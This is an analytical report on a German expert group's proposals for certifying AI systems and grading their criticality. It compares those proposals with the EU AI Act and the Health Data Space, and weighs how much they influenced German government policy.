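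The European Commission proposed a regulation on a European Health Data Space in May 2022, more than a year before the white paper appeared. The regulation took effect in March 2025, but most of its rules on reusing data apply only from March 2029. Hospitals and other data holders will then have to make health data available for certain purposes, including training AI. Users will need a permit and must work in a secure environment, much as they would at the white paper's data trustee. They will receive anonymised data unless that is not enough for their purpose, and patients can opt out.

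Neither law helps the car rental company, which would still have to ask its customers for consent or justify the new use under the GDPR's general rules.

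## Which AI systems did the group want certified, and did its advice reach German policy?

Working Group 3 had already worked out what certifying AI should involve before it proposed certified anonymisation methods in 2023. Heesen, Müller-Quade and Stefan Wrobel, the head of a Fraunhofer institute for data analysis, led the November 2020 white paper on certification, with 17 co-authors. Under the paper's definition, a certificate is usually valid for a limited time, and a manufacturer's own declaration doesn't count as one.

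### Which systems need a certificate

The authors thought that most AI systems need no certificate. Whether a system needs one depends on its criticality, by which they meant both the harm it could do and how much freedom people have to avoid or correct its decisions. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner works while its owners are out and can't intervene, but this is usually harmless. If the robot also collects data about the home and sends them to the manufacturer, its criticality rises.

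As criticality rises, the state should do more. The table gives the paper's levels, from lowest to highest.

| Who checks the system | Example in the paper |
|---|---|
| Nobody, or a body the manufacturer chooses | Spam filter, software that detects plagiarism |
| The manufacturer or its customers, because the state requires it | None |
| An accredited independent body | Algorithm that allocates university places |
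| A public authority | Credit scoring by companies with great market power |
| An official approval body, before anyone may use the system | Self-driving cars on public roads |
| Nobody, because the state bans or restricts the use | Remote biometric identification |

The authors set no thresholds between these levels, leaving them to further research and public debate. They wanted the state to decide who assesses criticality where certification is compulsory, and companies to do it themselves where it is voluntary.

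### What the tests would cover

Product certification examines the system, including its algorithm, data and effects on people. Process certification examines how a company develops, introduces and maintains the system. The authors recommended product certification or a mixture of the two. They doubted that certifying individual developers would be worth the cost.

Every certified system would have to meet six minimum criteria:

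- transparency, with decisions that people can trace and clear responsibility for them
- safety and reliability
- avoidance of unintended harm to people, other systems and the environment
- fairness and freedom from discrimination
- protection of privacy
- self-determination, which includes people knowing that they are dealing with AI

Manufacturers could also have their systems tested for open interfaces, user-friendliness, sustainability and clearly marked limits on what the system can do. Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel called this "certification plus" in the English summary of *Certification of AI systems*. It is odd that marking a system's limits is optional, since users who don't know them are more likely to cause the accidents that the minimum criteria should prevent.

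A footnote in the German paper also allows justified exceptions to the minimum criteria. An operator might disclose that it uses AI but not how the system works, for instance to avert a danger or protect trade secrets.

Some of the tests are fairly exact. One test of fairness is whether predictions are "well calibrated", meaning that if an algorithm gives each of 100 students an 80 percent chance of graduating, about 80 of them should graduate. For other tests, such as whether the system acts fairly, the tester has to decide what counts as a pass. According to the paper, hardly any standards for AI were specific enough in 2020, and testing bodies often lacked the expertise and software. As a result, for the most part nobody could yet have issued the certificate it described.

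### A certificate for a system that keeps learning

A certificate describes a system as it was when tested, but a system that goes on learning may behave differently a month later, even without an update. The authors therefore wanted regular re-certification, like periodic car inspections. The intervals could grow longer if nothing went wrong or if the manufacturer proved that further learning couldn't make the system less safe. Testers could keep a "frozen" copy of the old version and compare the new one with it. If a carmaker replaced only the part that recognises pedestrians, testers could certify that part alone, but would still have to check for problems in how it works with the rest of the car.

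In *Certification of AI* (2020), acatech's press release on the white paper, Müller-Quade complained that certification is often too slow and said that companies sometimes stop developing an IT system further because re-certification costs too much. This could make the system less secure as well as less useful if the abandoned improvements include fixes for known weaknesses. The white paper makes the same complaint more cautiously, about "some cases" (translated). The complaint is plausible, but the paper contains no figures or examples to establish how often this happens.

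Müller-Quade also wanted a good AI certificate to "maintain its validity regardless of technological progress". This is hard to combine with the regular re-certification in his own paper, because a test of a system's behaviour is informative only while that behaviour stays much the same. A certificate for the company's development process would last longer, but a good process can still produce a faulty system. He and his co-authors suggested that testers might accept the manufacturer's own benchmarks at re-certification. This would save time and money but sacrifice some of the independence that makes a certificate worth having.

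The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly addresses this problem by letting a company specify in advance how a high-risk system may change as it learns. Changes within those limits don't require a new assessment.

### How to measure criticality

The European Commission's draft of the Act, published in April 2021, sorted AI systems into four classes, from minimal risk, with no new obligations, to unacceptable risk, which meant a ban. The group responded that November with *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*, in which Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel supported the approach but asked for more criteria and for each system to be assessed in its own setting.

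They grouped the criteria into two dimensions. The first is possible harm to people's lives and other legally protected interests, such as privacy or freedom from discrimination, judged by how severe and how likely the harm is. The likelihood is usually unknown, so they proposed estimating it from how many people use the system and how often, how long a dangerous situation lasts, and whether users can contain it. Containing it is harder when the system passes its results to other systems, which then act on the same mistake.

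The second dimension is the freedom of the people affected. The Commission's draft already covered their dependence on the result, their vulnerability, their ability to reverse the outcome, and their legal remedies. The group added whether they can switch off or adjust the system, know enough to make a real choice, and can go to another provider. acatech's *AI regulation* (2021), the press release on the paper, illustrates this with stock-trading software, where it matters whether the program sells shares by itself or only advises the owner to sell.

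### Necessary, but not sufficient

The paper's subtitle calls criticality a "necessary but not sufficient" building block for trustworthy AI. Heesen and colleagues considered it insufficient because grading simplifies a complicated situation and people can hardly foresee all the harm a system may do. They wanted further protection once a system is in use, including monitoring, quick and simple ways to complain, and clear rules on liability. Between companies, a contract could generally make the user responsible for the results. Companies should not be able to shift responsibility wholesale to consumers, and public bodies should bear full responsibility for their own systems.

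In one of the short expert interviews at the end of the paper, Werner Damm, a safety researcher in Oldenburg, explained that engineers can trace how one part's failure might lead to an accident, even when that part uses AI. But they can't calculate how likely the accident is, because no reliable method gives the probability that a learning system will misclassify something.

Peter Dabrock, an ethicist in Erlangen, doubted the whole approach. He argued that if criticality depends on both the setting and what the system has learned, regulators can either write extremely detailed rules that keep up with every change, which would hold back innovation, or rely on liability and consumer protection after the event. Under the second option, he found it unclear what the grading adds beyond a rough first check. He also warned that the grading could create a false sense of security.

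His objection is strong against any grade meant to settle whether a system is trustworthy, but weaker against one used only to choose which systems to examine more closely, since authorities can't examine every spam filter. The authors mostly used the grade for the second purpose. They excluded deliberate misuse from it, and the 2022 paper on misuse listed independent testing and certification among its safeguards.

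### An example: allocating university places

The certification paper's algorithm for university places shows how the criteria work. Suppose that a single public office uses it for all applicants to a popular subject, and that its decisions take effect automatically. This is a possible assessment:

| Criterion | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Severity | No danger to life, but applicants may lose a year or a career, and a bias could shut out a whole group |
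| Use | Every applicant, in every admission round |
| Duration and control | A mistake may stay hidden until the offers go out, and is then hard to contain |
| Switching off or adjusting | Impossible for applicants |
| Informed choice | Little use, since applicants can't refuse the procedure |
| Reversing the result | A court may grant a place but can't give back a lost year |
| Other providers | None |

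The criticality is high, mainly because applicants have so little freedom. Detlef Houdeau went further in his interview for the paper, advising against AI that decides automatically where one provider has a monopoly and wrong decisions could do great damage overall. By that standard, the office's staff should at least make the final decision.

The AI Act also treats AI that decides on admission to education as high-risk. The group wanted an accredited independent body to certify such an algorithm, but the Act lets the provider assess it itself. The provider has to manage risks, document the system and make human oversight possible, but no outside body has to confirm this before the system goes into use.

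The same algorithm would have low criticality if a careers website used it to suggest courses, since visitors could ignore the suggestions or try another site. The Act probably wouldn't class that use as high-risk either.

The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and its obligations for general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the 2024 text, the rules for most high-risk systems, including those used in university admission, would apply from August 2026, and the rules for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The group had described this shortage of standards five years earlier.

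### Did officials use the papers?

The most direct evidence of influence would be an official text that cites one of the group's papers in support of a decision. The German government's 2019 report on the first year of its AI strategy, *Zwischenbericht Ein Jahr KI-Strategie*, cites the platform as the source of a chart on the number of AI publications worldwide. Germany's roadmap for AI standards, the *Normungsroadmap KI*, describes the platform as the central forum for dialogue on AI and notes that it now monitors how the government carries out the AI strategy. These passages show that officials knew the platform and gave it work, but neither passage takes up a recommendation from Working Group 3.

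The order of events also limits how much influence the papers can have had:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2018 | The government adopts its AI strategy |
| April 2019 | The group publishes its first white paper, which cites the strategy |
| June 2020 | The government comments on the Commission's plans for regulating AI |
| 28 October 2020 | Date of the final report by the Bundestag's inquiry commission on AI |
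| 20 November 2020 | The platform releases the certification paper |
| 2 December 2020 | The cabinet adopts an update of the AI strategy |

The finished certification paper came too late for the inquiry commission, whose report was dated three weeks earlier, according to INPUT Consulting, a consultancy that published extracts from it. The paper could hardly have shaped the strategy update, which the cabinet adopted 12 days after the paper's release, according to the industry association Bitkom (2020). Officials may have seen drafts or read the group's short discussion paper of April 2020. In a reply printed by the Deutscher Bundestag before that summer, the government said that all available reports were feeding into the update, but this is too general to show that any particular report had an influence.

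According to the certification paper's summary of the government's June 2020 comments, the government already wanted more than two levels of risk, attention to each system's use, and repeated tests for systems that keep learning. All three are among the main recommendations of the paper, which appeared five months later.

The government's Data Ethics Commission had already used the idea of criticality levels in 2019, drawing on work by the computer scientists Katharina Zweig and Tobias Krafft, who later co-wrote the group's criticality paper. The group's advice may therefore resemble official policy because the two share sources.

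### Similarities in the AI Act

The final AI Act is closer to the group's position than the 2021 draft was in at least three ways. When the Commission decides whether to add a type of system to the high-risk list, it must now consider whether a person can override the system's decisions. A system on the list can be exempt from the strict rules if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, so the assessment depends more on the individual system. People can also complain to a supervisory authority.

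However, consumer organisations also campaigned for a right to complain, and hundreds of other groups commented on the draft, so a similarity to the group's paper does not show that lawmakers had read it. Germany's implementing law is unlikely to show the group's influence on risk classes, because the Act applies directly and national law mainly has to name the authorities and set penalties.

### Access to the minister

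The evidence that the platform can reach decision-makers is much stronger. Anja Karliczek, the research minister from 2018 to 2021, provided a statement as co-chair for the platform's position paper on the coronavirus crisis. Certification also reached co-chair level as a theme of another position paper, for which idw quoted Karl-Heinz Streibich, then president of acatech and the other co-chair.

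On 22 June 2026 the steering committee met in Berlin with the current minister, Dorothee Bär. The main topic was the government's new AI roadmap, which has 25 milestones and aims for AI to generate ten percent of Germany's economic output by 2030. In a talk on cybersecurity, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, a member of Working Group 3, warned that AI agents could automate attacks and multiply them on an unprecedented scale, while AI systems were becoming part of critical infrastructure (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2026). In the discussion, members asked for clearer communication of these risks and more research on new kinds of attack.

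A member of the group presented its subject at a meeting with the minister responsible for AI research. But the government had already drawn up the roadmap, and the platform's account mentions no change to it after the talk. The clearest commitment in the account is that the platform will do more analyses, on what makes AI succeed in key industries.

### How independent and useful is the advice?

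In the Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Fortschrittsbericht 2024/2025*, Bär credits the platform with bringing together the decisive people, making their knowledge available and questioning developments in AI where necessary. Bär co-chairs the platform, so this praise is not independent, and the passage names no policy that changed as a result of the platform's work. The platform also monitors the government's AI strategy, which raises a similar problem because a member of that government helps to lead the platform.

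The effect of the recommendations is hard to check because they are so general. In the certification paper, Heesen and colleagues listed what politicians, researchers, companies and civil society "could" do. Politicians, for example, could support test sites, help define the thresholds for criticality, and strengthen teaching about AI in schools. The list has no deadlines or budgets and doesn't assign tasks to particular ministries, so almost any later programme for testing AI would fit it. Bitkom made a similar criticism of the government's strategy update, which it said lacked clear priorities and targets for measuring success.

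The authors' employers also had an interest in the outcome. Six of the 20 authors worked for companies that might have to pay for certification, including ABB, Bosch, Deutsche Telekom and SAP. The paper warns repeatedly against overregulation. Another five came from Fraunhofer institutes, and Wrobel's institute was already developing tests for AI. The paper recommends that certifiers work with research institutes and involve them in technically difficult cases. This may be good advice, because the institutes have expertise that testing bodies lacked, but it would also bring the institutes work. One author came from the German Trade Union Confederation and none from a consumer association, although the certificates were supposed to reassure consumers, among others.
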